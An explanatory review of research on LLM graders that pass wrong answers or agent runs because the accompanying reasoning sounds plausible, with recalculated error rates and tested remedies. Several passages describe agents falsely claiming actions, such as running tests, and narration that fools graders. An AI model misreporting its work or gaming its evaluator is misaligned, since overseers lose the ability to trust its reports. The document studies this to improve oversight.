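# Why model-based graders accept plausible but unsupported reasoning, and how reference material and cited evidence change their verdicts

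## What is a model-based grader, and what does it mean for one to be sycophantic toward reasoning?

A model-based grader is a language model that reads another system's output and returns a verdict or score. Researchers often call it a "judge" or "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The system being graded is the candidate, usually also a language model. People used to do this grading, but human raters are slow and costly and often disagree with one another. Older automatic metrics, which compare an output with a fixed reference text, work poorly on open-ended writing. A language model can follow written instructions about what to look for and apply them to as many outputs as its operator will pay for. One way it can err is by passing a bad answer because the accompanying reasoning reads well.

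### What a grader receives and returns

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) writes the grader as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the output or pair of outputs under review, C is everything else the grader's operator gives it, and ŷ is the verdict. The grader marks a single output on its own, or picks the better of a pair. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that marking single outputs estimates how often a candidate is correct, while comparing pairs estimates how often one candidate beats another. The verdict may be "correct" or "incorrect", a rating on a scale, or a score for each of several criteria, often with a written explanation.

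Graders differ mostly in C. Many operators supply a rubric, a list of criteria. The grader can mark all the criteria at once or one at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) treats marking them one at a time as primary, because a good impression on one criterion can influence the marks on the others.

Some operators also give the grader a reference answer, which they take to be correct, to compare with the candidate's answer. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a typical grading prompt. The prompt contains the question, the true answer and the candidate's answer, with instructions to accept a longer, shorter or unsimplified answer if the substance matches. The grader must return "correct", "incorrect" or "erroneous", the last being for refusals and off-topic answers.

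Source material means the documents, instructions or records that the candidate's output had to respect. In *GRACE* (2026), a project on reasoning over Canadian law, the grader receives the full statute and must work through it before reading the candidate's conclusion. It scores separately whether the legal claims can be traced to the statute and whether the reasoning supports the conclusion.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a grader that missed an error because it lacked the source material. A user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them, although one gave a price range per square foot. A grader that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, but the same grader flagged the error once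 it had the passages. Without them, the reply seems appropriately careful, since an assistant should decline to guess when information is missing. Kumar and colleagues add that standard grading templates have no slot for much of the context a candidate was working under, such as its operator's standing instructions or the tools it called.

On benchmarks, graders replace human markers, and the share of outputs they pass becomes the published score. In training, developers use graders' verdicts as a reward signal or to filter machine-written training data, so the new model becomes more likely to produce whatever the grader approves. Graders also review agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or searching the web as well as writing text. These graders may have tools of their own. The grader in *DUET* (2026) can open the agent's files, search the full text of every page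 the agent read, and redo its calculations.

### Sycophancy toward a user and sycophancy toward reasoning

Sycophancy usually means a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) describes it as a tendency to align responses with the user's beliefs. For example, a model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user replies "I think it's Sydney", and the model apologises and switches to Sydney. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers, 44 of which deal with this kind of behaviour.

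Other papers use "sycophancy" more broadly to include flattery, softened criticism or one-sided selection of facts. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed widely about which behaviours count. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Here, sycophancy toward reasoning means a grader's tendency to pass an output because its reasoning is plausible, though unsupported. This stretches the word further, because a grader usually has no user to please. Nobody in its prompt has stated a belief or pushed back on an earlier answer. Every behaviour in the taxonomy of Ye and colleagues is directed at a user's opinions or at the user as a person, so a researcher who follows that usage would call the grader's failure credulity, with some justification. Cai, Wang and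 colleagues (2026) call it "plausibility capture" in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, and note that it arises without the user pressure that sycophancy researchers study.

In both failures, the model adopts a position because the text in front of it argues for that position. The failures still differ, since Kim and Khashabi found that the same argument sways a model more when a user presents it as a rebuttal than when it is one of two answers shown side by side. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses "reasoning sycophancy" for a different failure, in which a candidate's own chain of reasoning gives way to pressure from a user. That paper uses graders only to detect this failure.

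The definition includes the word "because", so a missed error alone does not show that a grader is sycophantic toward reasoning. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) reports a test in which the researchers took one high-scoring data-science project, planted seven faults in it one at a time, and had each grader mark each copy. Only one fault, simulated data, changed the score substantially. The graders did badly, but the test does not show whether persuasive writing hid the other faults or whether the graders would have missed them in bare code too.

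To isolate the effect of the reasoning, an experimenter has to hold the answer fixed and change what comes with it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, have the grader mark each answer once alone and once with the candidate's reasoning, then take the difference. Cai and colleagues add two controls, an empty, generic explanation and an explanation that belongs to a different question. These help separate the effect of having any explanation from the effect of having one that argues for the answer being graded.

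Three better-known biases can occur with no reasoning on display at all:

- A grader with a length preference favours the longer response even when a shorter one is clearer or more accurate, a bias that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists under the name "verbosity".
- A grader with a position preference favours whichever response sits in a certain slot, first or second, regardless of what the response contains.
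- A grader with a self-preference rates text from its own model, or from its model family, above comparable text from elsewhere, a tendency that *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) counts among the known faults of graders.

### Wrong answers, lucky answers and invented actions

Plausible reasoning can mislead a grader in different ways, which call for different remedies. The examples here are invented unless a source is named.

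Suppose a candidate is asked how many days there are from 28 February 2024 to 3 March. It writes: "February has 28 days, so 1 March is the next day, and 3 March comes two days after that. The answer is three." The reasoning is fluent and each step follows from the one before, but the answer is wrong. Because 2024 was a leap year, the right number is four. Tu and colleagues describe a real example in which a candidate had to name the woman in a Green Day music video. It first placed the song on the wrong album, then told a consistent story and named the wrong person. The later steps don't reveal an early mistake of this kind. A reference answer should make it easy to catch, since in the date example the grader would only have to compare three with four.

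Suppose a candidate is asked whether 91 is prime and replies that it is not, because its digits add up to 10 and 10 is not prime. The answer is right (91 is 7 × 13), but the reasoning is invalid, since the digits of 19 also add up to 10 and 19 is prime. A grader is correct to pass this output if its operator asked it to check only the answer, but mistaken if it was asked to grade a proof or an explanation. A reference answer will not prevent this mistake, because the candidate's answer matches it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* uses the term "fallacy oversight" for when a grader ignores logical errors in the steps and looks only at the final result.

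In the last kind, an agent claims an action that the record does not show. For example, a coding agent finishes its job with the message "I fixed the bug and ran the full test suite; all 212 tests pass," but the log of its actions shows edits to two files and no test run. The fix may still be correct, but a grader cannot tell that the claim about the tests is unsupported from the message or from a reference solution to the bug. It needs access to the log and has to read it. The grading prompt in *DUET* includes a warning about this problem, which says that trusting an answer's claim to have checked its figures against a company's annual filing "is not grading".

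### Three rates and one formula

To measure this, researchers need a set of outputs whose correctness they already know. The true pass rate is the share of correct outputs that the grader passes, and the false pass rate is the share of wrong outputs that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the statistical terms for these rates, sensitivity and 1 − specificity. If a grader is sycophantic toward reasoning on wrong answers, its false pass rate rises when the reasoning is added.

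Balanced accuracy puts the two rates into one number. It is the mean of the true pass rate and the share of wrong outputs that the grader rejects:

balanced accuracy = (true pass rate + 1 − false pass rate) / 2

Chance gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Plain accuracy can make a grader look much better than it is. On a set where 90% of the outputs are correct, a grader that passes everything has a plain accuracy of 0.9 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

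Published figures need careful reading because their labels and denominators vary. Cai and colleagues report rejection rates, so subtracting them from one gives acceptance rates. Tu and colleagues define "overconfidence" as the share of incorrect answers that the grader accepts, but in their table the overconfident verdicts, wrongly rejected answers and correct verdicts add up to 100%, so the table divides by all answers, not just the incorrect ones. What counts as "wrong" may also depend on a chosen threshold. *RubricCraft* (2026), for example, computes its false pass rate over outputs with fewer than 80% of their target cells right.

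An ordinary evaluation yields none of these rates. It yields one number, the share of outputs that the grader passed, and readers tend to take that number for the candidate's accuracy. The link between the two is simple. If a is the share of the candidate's outputs that are really correct, then

measured pass rate = a × true pass rate + (1 − a) × false pass rate

The first term counts the correct outputs the grader accepted, and the second counts the wrong ones it accepted. Fiedler and Lee et al. both start from this relation, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the classical misclassification relationship.

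An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate is correct on 40% of its outputs (a = 0.40), and the grader has a true pass rate of 0.95 and a false pass rate of 0.50. The correct outputs contribute 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 to the measured pass rate and the wrong ones contribute 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, so the candidate scores 0.68 when its real accuracy is 0.40. At these rates, the grader overstates the accuracy of every candidate below about 91% and understates it for those above. It also makes improvements look smaller. A true gain of 10 points appears as 4.5, because each unit of real improvement raises the measured rate only by the difference between the two pass rates (0.45).

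So far the grader's error rates have been the same for every candidate, but they can differ if wrong answers pass more often when their reasoning reads well. Suppose two candidates are each correct 40% of the time, but one writes terse notes and the other writes fluent explanations. The grader passes 20% of wrong answers with terse notes and 50% of wrong answers with fluent explanations. A third candidate writes as fluently as the second but is correct only 30% of the time.

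| Invented candidate | Really correct | True pass rate | False pass rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Fluent | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Fluent, less accurate | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.635 |

The first two candidates are equally good, but the grader scores them 18 points apart because of their prose. The third is worse than the terse candidate but still scores higher. The gap between the first two equals the share of wrong answers times the difference in false pass rates (0.60 × 0.30), so prose can distort a ranking most on hard tasks, where most answers are wrong.

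Given the two rates, the real accuracy is the measured pass rate minus the false pass rate, all divided by the difference between the two rates. For the fluent candidate this gives (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.40, which matches its real accuracy. But the rates have to come from that candidate's own outputs. With the terse candidate's rates, the same calculation gives (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.64, and most of the error remains.

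Fiedler found a reversal of this general kind in real data. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, the true difference in accuracy between two models was +0.003, but the difference calculated from one grader's raw verdicts was −0.046. This case doesn't show that the models' prose caused the reversal, and a grader's error rates can differ between the models it grades for other reasons.

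The correction also fails when the grader can barely tell right from wrong, because the two pass rates are then nearly equal and the divisor is close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on graders that review transaction agents in production, concludes that when such a grader reports almost no failures, we learn almost nothing about how many there were.

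## Does seeing the candidate's reasoning help a grader or mislead it?

A candidate's reasoning might reveal an error that the grader would never suspect from the answer alone, or it might make a wrong answer look right. Tu and colleagues had ten graders mark the same answers with and without the reasoning and found both effects. On factual questions, the harm was usually larger than the benefit, and it was largest when the reasoning came from the strongest candidate.

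### How the test worked

Tu and colleagues used 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions (NQ) covers single facts, HotpotQA requires combining several, GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and MATH500 contains competition mathematics. Four candidate models wrote out their reasoning and then a short answer. Three were open Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (8B, 14B and 32B), and the fourth was the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1.

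The graders ranged from Qwen3-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tu and colleagues call GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.1 "strong" because of their size and their own accuracy on NQ, and the other seven "weak". Another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the dataset's reference answer.

Under the grading prompt, the grader had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a rejection can mean either that it judged the answer wrong or that it couldn't tell. It also had to give its verdict with no other words. Tu and colleagues list this one-word format as a limitation, since a grader that could work through the question first might depend less on the candidate's account of it.

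### Factual questions

On NQ, only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. When Qwen3-8B graded them, it passed 57.8% when it saw only the answer and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude's pass rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8% when the reasoning was included. Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak graders, while strong graders are more selective and can sometimes use it as evidence.

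The strong graders look less impressive when we separate true and false pass rates. The published "overconfidence" figures are shares of all answers, so we divide them by 76.8%, the share of answers that were wrong, to get the false pass rate. For Qwen3-8B, this is 38.2 / 76.8, or 50%, without the reasoning and 65.8 / 76.8, or 86%, with it. The true pass rate is the share of correct answers that the grader accepted. With the reasoning, Claude rejected 10.2 of the 23.2 percentage points of answers that were correct, so its true pass rate is (23.2 − 10.2) / 23.2, or 56%. We calculated all the rates in this table this way from the published NQ figures. Each cell gives the rate for the answer alone, then the rate for the answer with its reasoning.

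| Grader | False pass rate | True pass rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% → 81% | 84% → 94% | 0.67 → 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% → 80% | 95% → 94% | 0.60 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% → 92% | 90% → 97% | 0.56 → 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% → 74% | 94% → 94% | 0.68 → 0.60 |
| GLM-4-32B | 61% → 83% | 97% → 99% | 0.68 → 0.58 |
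| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 75% → 85% | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% | 0.81 → 0.74 |

Nine of the ten graders have lower balanced accuracy when they see the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 improves slightly, but the sample contains only 116 correct answers, so a gain that small could be due to chance.

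Whether seeing the reasoning helped Claude depends on the measure. Its verdicts agreed with the truth 75.8% of the time without the reasoning and 84.0% with it, which Tu and colleagues treat as an improvement. But a grader that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8% on this set. With the reasoning, Claude became much better at rejecting wrong answers and much worse at recognising correct ones. Somebody filtering training data might accept that trade, because a wrong example may do more damage than a missing one, but it would be a poor trade for somebody who wants to know which individual answers are right.

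Tu and colleagues also counted how often graders changed their verdicts after seeing the reasoning. Qwen3-8B switched from rejecting a wrong answer to accepting it in 34.0% of all cases. Claude did this in 0.6% of cases, and in another 16.6% it switched from accepting a wrong answer to rejecting it. One of their examples suggests how reasoning can help a grader. The candidate was asked when Toyota first came to the United States and answered 1958, but the reference answer was 1957. The candidate mentioned in its reasoning that some sources give 1957 for the first import, which the answer alone didn't show, and a strong grader that saw this rejected the answer.

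By the same calculation, seeing the reasoning made two strong graders less accurate on HotpotQA. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.73. DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 0.73 to 0.62 because it passed only 32% of correct answers with the reasoning, down from 62%. Claude has no usable figure because its published pass rates and overconfidence figures on HotpotQA are identical to Llama-3.1-8B's, presumably due to a copying error.

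Qwen3-8B, which graded its own answers in some of these tests, was no more lenient when the context showed that it had written them. Tu and colleagues tested this by asking each Qwen3 model to grade an answer immediately after writing it. Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its answers in this setting, compared with 61.7% when it received the same kind of answer and reasoning that an outside grader would.

### Reasoning from a stronger candidate

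The division between weak and strong graders is less clear when the candidate is better. Six of the graders also marked answers by DeepSeek-V3.1, which got 46.4% of the NQ questions right. The graders' rates are again calculated from the published shares, this time dividing by 53.6% for wrong answers and 46.4% for correct ones.

| Grader of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers | False pass rate | True pass rate | Balanced accuracy |
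|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% | 0.76 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% → 93% | 82% → 98% | 0.76 → 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% → 98% | 92% → 99% | 0.79 → 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% | 0.88 → 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% → 94% | 78% → 98% | 0.80 → 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% | 0.90 → 0.57 |

All six graders accepted far more wrong answers and ended up close to chance. Claude was the most resistant, but it still went from passing about one wrong answer in nine to almost two in three, and it also passed fewer correct answers. The reasoning here made Claude worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient.

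When GPT-4o saw only the answers, it passed 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong ones and 30% of Qwen3-8B's, so DeepSeek-V3.1's mistakes were easier to reject until the reasoning was included. This counts against the explanation that a stronger candidate simply makes subtler mistakes. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning is more plausible and better organised, though they did not test this directly.

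On NQ, seeing the candidate's reasoning generally raised GPT-4o's false pass rate more when the candidate was stronger. The rate went from 30% to 29% on Qwen3-8B's answers, from 29% to 37% on Qwen3-14B's, from 32% to 38% on Qwen3-32B's and from 17% to 87% on DeepSeek-V3.1's (all recalculated). GPT-4o was a strong grader by the paper's definition in all four cases, so it seems more useful to ask whether a grader is strong relative to the candidate it is grading.

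Claude's figures warrant more caution. When shown no reasoning, it passed 43.0% of Qwen3-8B's NQ answers but only 11.8% of Qwen3-32B's, although Qwen3-32B was right more often. The change in candidate probably doesn't explain so large a drop, and some of Claude's other published figures are inconsistent. The main finding doesn't depend on Claude, since the verdicts of the other five graders of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers all shifted in the same direction.

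### Mathematics

In mathematics, the candidate's reasoning is useful because the grader can follow the calculation. A grader that sees only "the answer is 42" has to solve the problem itself, and these graders had no room to do so.

The GSM8K results show some of this benefit but exaggerate it. When Qwen3-8B graded its own answers, its verdicts were correct 75.2% of the time without the reasoning and 94.6% with it. But 94.0% of the answers were correct, so a grader that passed everything would have done almost as well, and Qwen3-8B passed 99.0% when it could see the reasoning. It then rejected hardly any correct answers, but the number of wrong answers it passed rose from 12 to 26 out of 30 (calculated from the published shares).

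Seeing DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning also led all six graders to accept more wrong answers on GSM8K. GPT-4o passed 5 of the 22 wrong answers without the reasoning and 16 with it, while Claude passed 3 without it and 6 with it. But Claude also passed more of the correct answers, 88% instead of 57%, so its balanced accuracy rose from about 0.72 to 0.81. With only 22 wrong answers, that improvement is a rough estimate, but it suggests that visible reasoning can help a strong grader more than it hurts.

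MATH500 offers a better test because Tu and colleagues built a balanced set of Qwen3-8B's answers, 70 correct and 70 wrong. The counts below are converted from the published shares.

| Grader | Wrong answers passed (of 70) | Correct answers passed (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 → 59 | 62 → 70 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 → 61 | 66 → 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 → 49 | 56 → 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 → 61 | 70 → 70 |
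| GPT-4o | 1 → 6 | 65 → 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 → 38 | 68 → 55 |

In mathematics, only Llama-3.1-8B, a weak grader, did better overall when it saw the reasoning. The two smaller Qwen3 models did much worse, and the three strong graders did slightly worse. So the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the grader is weak or strong.

### What happens when the reasoning is disrupted

Tu and colleagues then investigated which features of the reasoning graders respond to. To disrupt its fluency, they inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into Qwen3-8B's reasoning on NQ, such as one giving the freezing and boiling points of water. To test factuality, they made some or all of the inserted sentences false. They used a different selection of questions for these tests, on which 44.8% of the answers were correct. The table gives the share of all answers that each grader passed.

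| Grader | Answer only | Original reasoning | True insertions at start | True insertions at end | False insertions at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8% | 87.4% | 58.0% | 81.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 85.0% | 74.8% | 88.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
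| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Irrelevant sentences at the start lowered every grader's pass rate, though only barely for Llama-3.1-8B, and usually had less effect at the end. False insertions often lowered the rate further, but more false sentences did not reliably produce more rejections. GPT-4o's pass rate was 18.4% with four true insertions, 13.4% with one false, 7.8% in the next-to-last condition and 23.4% in the condition labelled wholly false. The prompt printed for that last condition leaves one sentence true, so the labels may be slightly off.

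Tu and colleagues conclude that fluency and factuality both drive graders' decisions, and that even weak graders can notice problems when they are obvious enough. The first conclusion holds if "fluency" means that the reasoning stays on the subject, because the inserted sentences were themselves fluent. The second is harder to accept, because putting a fact about boiling water in front of an answer doesn't make the answer wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed 1.0% of answers in a set where 44.8% were correct, so it must have rejected nearly 98% of the correct ones. The test shows that graders react to odd text, but not whether they can find a false step in an argument, because none of the insertions had anything to do with the question.

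Tu and colleagues point out that bad reasoning is some evidence of a bad answer, so a grader that ignores it completely loses information, even when the task is only to mark the answer. They also doubt that a grader can check a chain of reasoning when it can't determine whether the answer is right, since checking the chain takes more knowledge and skill.

### Remedies for agents' unsupported narration

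When the candidate is an agent, its reasoning narrates actions that a grader could check against the record. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine graders on 800 records of agents using websites and found that unsupported narration raised the false pass rate even though the actions and screenshots stayed the same. The paper also tried several remedies that need no retraining.

The simplest remedy was to warn the grader to base its decision on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. Against the kind of narration that misled graders most, the warning cut the rise in GPT-4o's false pass rate from 27 points to 18. For o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and Claude Sonnet 4, it cut the rise from 7.5 points to 3. For Pixtral-12B, a small open model, the rise only fell from 36 points to 32.

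The second remedy was a rubric, in which the grader first listed the key points the task required and then checked the record against them. The rubric helped some graders but not others. Its prompt also included strict instructions, such as to fail any run whose search filters did not exactly match the request, so it raised the standard for passing as well as organising the check.

Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same grader helped a little. GPT-4o's false pass rate rose by about 93% with four votes and about 84% with 32. (These appear to be proportional increases, since the paper gives 93.8% as GPT-4o's proportional increase in its main comparison.) A majority vote removes errors that a grader makes occasionally, but if the grader passes a bad run in most of its attempts, more votes make that mistake more likely.

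Longer thinking did somewhat better. When Claude Sonnet 4's thinking budget went from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the increase in its false pass rate shrank from about 36% to 22%. Against a milder kind of narration, the benefit levelled off at around 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and then diminished.

The most drastic way to keep reasoning from misleading a grader is to hide it and grade from the actions and screenshots alone. But when the researchers removed the agents' original, unaltered reasoning, the graders' true pass rates fell, by about 13 points for o4-mini. The paper suggests that graders fail to interpret some actions correctly without the reasoning. For example, a click on an unlabelled button may be hard to interpret unless the agent has written down what the button was for.

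### Do the remedies make graders stricter or more discerning?

*Gaming the Judge* argues that such remedies mostly change how strict a grader is without making it better at telling real progress from fake. The warning and the removal of reasoning cut the share of verdicts that narration could flip by up to 30–40%, but also lowered the rate of true passes by 10 to 20 points.

We can test this reading by checking which runs the grader stops passing. A grader that only becomes stricter passes fewer successful and failed runs alike. If its judgement is any good, it should drop its most doubtful passes first, which should raise its precision, the share of passed runs that are genuine successes. A grader that becomes more discerning rejects more failed runs while still passing nearly all of the successful ones.

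By this test, hiding the reasoning looks worse than making the grader stricter. True passes fell, but precision did not improve substantially. If precision stayed exactly the same, false passes fell only in proportion to true passes. For o4-mini, that means passing about 67% of successful runs instead of about 80%, and about 5.3% of failed runs instead of about 6.4%. Cancelling one in six of its original passes at random would give the same figures. Its balanced accuracy would fall from 0.87 to about 0.81, so seeing the reasoning was helping it tell successful runs from failed ones.

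Whether a grader should see the reasoning depends on how easily it is misled. As a rough calculation, suppose that every failed run came with unsupported narration. o4-mini would still do slightly better with the reasoning visible, with a false pass rate of about 14% and a balanced accuracy of about 0.83, compared with 0.81 when the reasoning is hidden. GPT-4o would do worse with the reasoning visible, because its false pass rate would be about 56% and its balanced accuracy about 0.68. Even if hiding the reasoning lowered its true pass rate by as much as 13 points and left its false pass rate at the original 29%, its balanced accuracy would be about 0.75. If misleading narration is rare, the case for showing the reasoning is stronger for both graders.

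It is plausible but unproven that the warning only made GPT-4o stricter. The warning reduced the rise in GPT-4o's false passes by nine points. If it also lowered true passes by 10 to 20 points, GPT-4o got no better at distinguishing records that should pass from those that should fail, unless the warning also lowered its false pass rate on the original records. The reported differences don't settle this. Researchers would need both pass rates, with and without the warning, for each kind of narration. The results for votes and longer thinking are missing the same data.

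Strictness doesn't account for all the differences between graders. On the original records, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each passed 84.1% of successful runs, but GPT-5-mini passed 7.8% of failed runs and Claude Sonnet 4 passed 15.6%. GPT-5-mini was therefore better at telling successful runs from failed ones here, but we can't say with confidence that any of the prompts improved this ability.

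The labels are also open to doubt. GPT-5 decided whether the agent had succeeded in 500 of the 800 records, and it saw the original reasoning when it did so. A grader without the reasoning may therefore have disagreed with GPT-5 partly because it had seen less, which would make hiding the reasoning look more harmful than it is. The researchers compared GPT-5's verdicts with one person's on 50 tasks and found perfect agreement. But the precision and recall they report for other models on those tasks imply that only two or four of the 50 runs succeeded, so the comparison is weak evidence that GPT-5 can recognise success.

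### Newer graders

No one appears to have repeated Tu and colleagues' test on graders newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest evidence comes from grading computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 graders, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 1,019 runs that people had labelled. In the standard setting, the grader sees the agent's stated reasoning and actions at every step, but only the last five screenshots.

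Removing the stated reasoning but keeping the actions lowered average accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts. For comparison, rerunning the same grader on the same input with some randomness changed 6–9% of verdicts. Removing the actions as well lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of verdicts.

Removing the reasoning made some verdicts wrong and corrected others. If 11.6% of verdicts changed and the net loss of accuracy was 1.8 points, then about 6.7% went from right to wrong and 4.9% went from wrong to right. The stated reasoning therefore helped slightly more often than it hurt, though some of the changes in both directions must be noise. Sun and colleagues attribute graders' leniency to their reliance on the agent's own narrative, but this experiment gives that explanation only modest support, because most of the effect came from the list of actions. We also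 can't tell from the averages whether removing the reasoning reduced false passes.

These graders are still lenient. Across all 27 graders, about two-thirds of the errors came from accepting an incomplete task. On a subset of 284 hard runs, many of which ended with a false report of success, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 30% of the failed runs. The researchers chose this subset because human annotators had disagreed about these runs, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary work.

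Giving the graders more thinking or combining their votes made little difference here. More thinking raised the weakest grader's score by a few points and the best grader's by almost nothing. A majority vote among the top three graders beat the best single grader by only about a point, because the three tended to make the same mistakes. *AJ-Bench* (2026), which tested graders that can use tools, also found no reliable benefit from more thinking. GPT-5-mini generally did better at a medium thinking setting than at a low one, but did not consistently improve further at a high one, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with thinking switched on.

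A grader can also be too lenient when there is no reasoning to read. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing pairs of closely related computer tasks. They made wrong examples by matching a recording with the instruction for the other task in its pair. The recordings contained screenshots and actions but no agent's narration. These are the results on the 528 harder examples for three graders that could search the recordings with tools.

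| Grader | Correct runs passed | Wrong runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.6% | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 24.6% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were strict, rejecting more than a quarter of the correct runs, as *Gaming the Judge* would lead us to expect when reasoning is absent. Some open models were very lenient on the same examples. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, reading the whole record at once, passed 95.2% of correct runs and 56.1% of wrong ones. Evidently, actions that look competent can mislead a grader even without narration. Lù and colleagues did not test the same runs with narration added, so we can't tell how much it would have changed these rates.

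### Showing the reasoning as a claim

A middle way between hiding the reasoning and taking it at face value is to let the grader read it but not count it as proof. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a grader for computer-use agents on this principle in *VeriCUA*. It breaks the task into requirements, looks for evidence on each, and labels everything it finds as either "attested" or "asserted". A file the grader has opened or a screenshot taken after an action is attested, while the agent's statement that it finished the job is only asserted. The grader can use an asserted claim to decide where to look next, but not to establish that a requirement was met.

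The researchers compared this grader with an ordinary one that read the record in a single pass. Both used Gemini 3 Flash. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary grader. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the published rates.

| Test environment | False pass rate | True pass rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 15.4% → 7.7% | 69.7% → 87.9% | 0.77 → 0.90 |
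| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 27.9% → 13.9% | 75.0% → 71.3% | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% → 5.4% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 0.68 → 0.77 |

Extra strictness can't explain these results, because false passes fell by half or more while true passes rose on AndroidWorld, held steady on ScienceBoard and dropped by less than four points on OSWorld. The new grader also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion. It returned no verdict in 18–30% of cases, which the researchers counted as rejections, so the true pass rates in the table already account for these cases.

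The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule about claims, because the new grader could also inspect the machine after the agent finished. It could open files and query databases that the ordinary grader didn't have, and this access may account for much of the gain. A direct test would give both graders the same access and change only whether an agent's claim can count as proof.

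## Why do graders accept reasoning they have not checked?

A grader might pass a wrong answer because it defers to whoever presents the reasoning, accepts statements as true by default, is swayed by fluent and confident wording, stays close to a conclusion it has already seen, or lacks the knowledge to find the error. Each explanation implies different conditions under which reasoning should mislead a grader. Most of the relevant experiments tested something slightly different from a grader reading a candidate's reasoning, so their results apply only partly.

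### Deference to a speaker

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings, which can reward agreement with the user. A model trained this way might also tend to agree when it grades. If so, it should be more likely to accept an argument when a person puts it forward than when the argument is just text to assess.

Kim and Khashabi tested this on eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. They sampled 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five datasets and collected cases where another model disagreed with the tested model. The tested model had been right in about half of these cases. In one condition, a user's follow-up message contained the other model's full reasoning, and the tested model had to choose a final answer. In the other, the tested model saw both answers side by side and picked the more accurate one.

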